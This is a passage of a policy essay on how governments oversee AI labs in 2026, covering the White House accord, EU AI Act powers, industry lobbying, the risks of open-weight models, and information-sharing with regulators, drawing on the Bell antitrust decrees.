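The White House accord of September 2026 is more detailed than the June order but has no legal force. The six companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they must hire outside auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

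The European Commission already has binding powers over companies that make general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let it demand documents from these companies, test their models, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million.

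| Measure | What the government can do | Binding? | Are the rules public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | Yes | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Test models for up to 30 days before release | No | The order is, but the framework is not |
| White House accord | Ask companies for audits and internal controls | No | Yes |
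| EU AI Act | Inspect models, order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines | Yes | Yes |

The strongest American power is therefore the least transparent. It suits emergencies, but other labs can learn little from its use about how to avoid the same treatment.

### When labs help write the rules

The AI industry has already influenced these measures. An earlier draft of the June order asked for 90 days of access to new models before release. Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, and the final version asks for no more than 30. Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors who will check them, so an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to avoid upsetting the client.

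Regulators need to know which tests are practical, and the labs know this best. Consulting them looks a bit like letting Bell propose its own remedy in 1954, but regulators can consult companies without giving in to them. The Justice Department's mistake was to depend on one company's advice and show the result to almost nobody before it was final.

When several labs compete, a regulator can get a second opinion from a company that knows the technology, which Bell's regulators lacked. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements a few weeks later. If OpenAI had told lawmakers that no lab could accept the stricter version, Anthropic's endorsement would have given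 them good reason to doubt it.

But a second opinion doesn't help when the labs all want the same thing.

### Weights that nobody can recall

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dario Amodei has argued that such models are harder to keep safe because a developer can't cut off users or update the safeguards once the weights are released. Trump's adviser David Sacks and other critics said extra scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition.

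Amodei is right about the technical point. If Anthropic had released Fable 5's weights in June, the government's order would have stopped further downloads from the company but left existing copies working. The European Commission has the same problem, since an order to withdraw an open model can't delete it from other people's computers.

Both labs also stand to gain from such rules, because they mainly sell closed models. OpenAI has also released an open model, and it told Axios that advances in Chinese open models were no argument against openness. A rule can favour closed models even if it applies to everyone equally. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required monitoring and other safeguards after a model's release. Nobel and colleagues point out that developers of the most advanced open models could not have complied. A closed lab could have done so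 by monitoring its own servers.

The labs' motives don't settle whether the rule would be a good one. That depends partly on how much harm a delay would prevent. Suppose open release brings benefits worth *b* a month, and testing for *t* months would reveal whether the model is dangerous. If there is a probability *p* that it is, and releasing it would then cause harm *H*, waiting is worthwhile when

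*p* × *H* > *b* × *t*.

If a three-month delay forgoes benefits of 10 a month and the potential harm (*H*) is 1,000, a lab should wait when it thinks the chance of danger is above 3%. But *H* should include only harm that the delay would prevent. If a foreign company is about to release an equally dangerous open model, waiting might prevent harm of only 100, which would raise the threshold to 30%. The best Chinese open model was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026, so a rule that covered only American developers would mostly delay the harm rather than prevent it.

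Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios noted that American models did not yet have detailed safety standards. The United States could stop American companies from offering a Chinese model, but it would have much more trouble finding private copies. It also has little control over users abroad.

Because nobody can recall open weights, they also protect users against governments and labs. Anthropic's customers lost two models without warning in June because of a dispute they had no part in. A hospital running an open model on its own computers would not have been affected. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

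The case for restricting open weights is therefore strongest for a new model with a dangerous ability that no open model has yet, and much weaker for a model that only matches what people can already download. A general order to release frontier weights to help competitors would cover both kinds of model. The 1956 decree carried no comparable risk, because a court could have changed the licence terms later and a patent licence didn't give anyone a working device.

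### Information for overseers, not competitors

A government could instead make labs share information with regulators and auditors without giving their technology to competitors. The 1982 Bell decree, for example, let Justice Department officials inspect AT&T's records, question its employees and demand written reports under oath. They could share what they learned only within the executive branch and with the FCC, except in legal proceedings, to enforce the decree, or where the law required disclosure. In most legal proceedings, they had to give AT&T ten days' notice before disclosing material it had marked as confidential.

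The AI Act works similarly. The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model and ask for access to its source code, but it has to protect trade secrets. In the United States, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a draft bill from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

The economic studies of Bell, IBM and Microsoft provide little evidence on whether this approach works, because they measured what happened when other companies could use a dominant firm's technology or reach its customers. A regulator who reads a lab's test results doesn't build a competing model, so this kind of sharing should produce little follow-on innovation and do little harm to the lab's incentive to invest, unless something leaks. No study has separated the effect of the 1982 inspection clause from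 that of the breakup.

The government was entitled to a great deal of information from Bell in the 1950s. In 1951 a court ordered the company to comply with requests for evidence, and federal investigators had already studied its patents in the 1930s. Yet the Defense Secretary signed a letter that AT&T had written. Access to records does little good if officials lack the time, the skill or the will to reach their own conclusions.

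The Justice Department's refusal to show Congress its files is a reason to have more than one overseer. If only one agency can see a lab's records, it can hide its own mistakes along with the lab's secrets. Hiding them would be harder with a second body that doesn't answer to the same officials, such as a congressional committee or an auditor the lab did not choose. Each additional overseer adds some risk of a leak, but most would need only test results and incident reports, not a copy of the weights.
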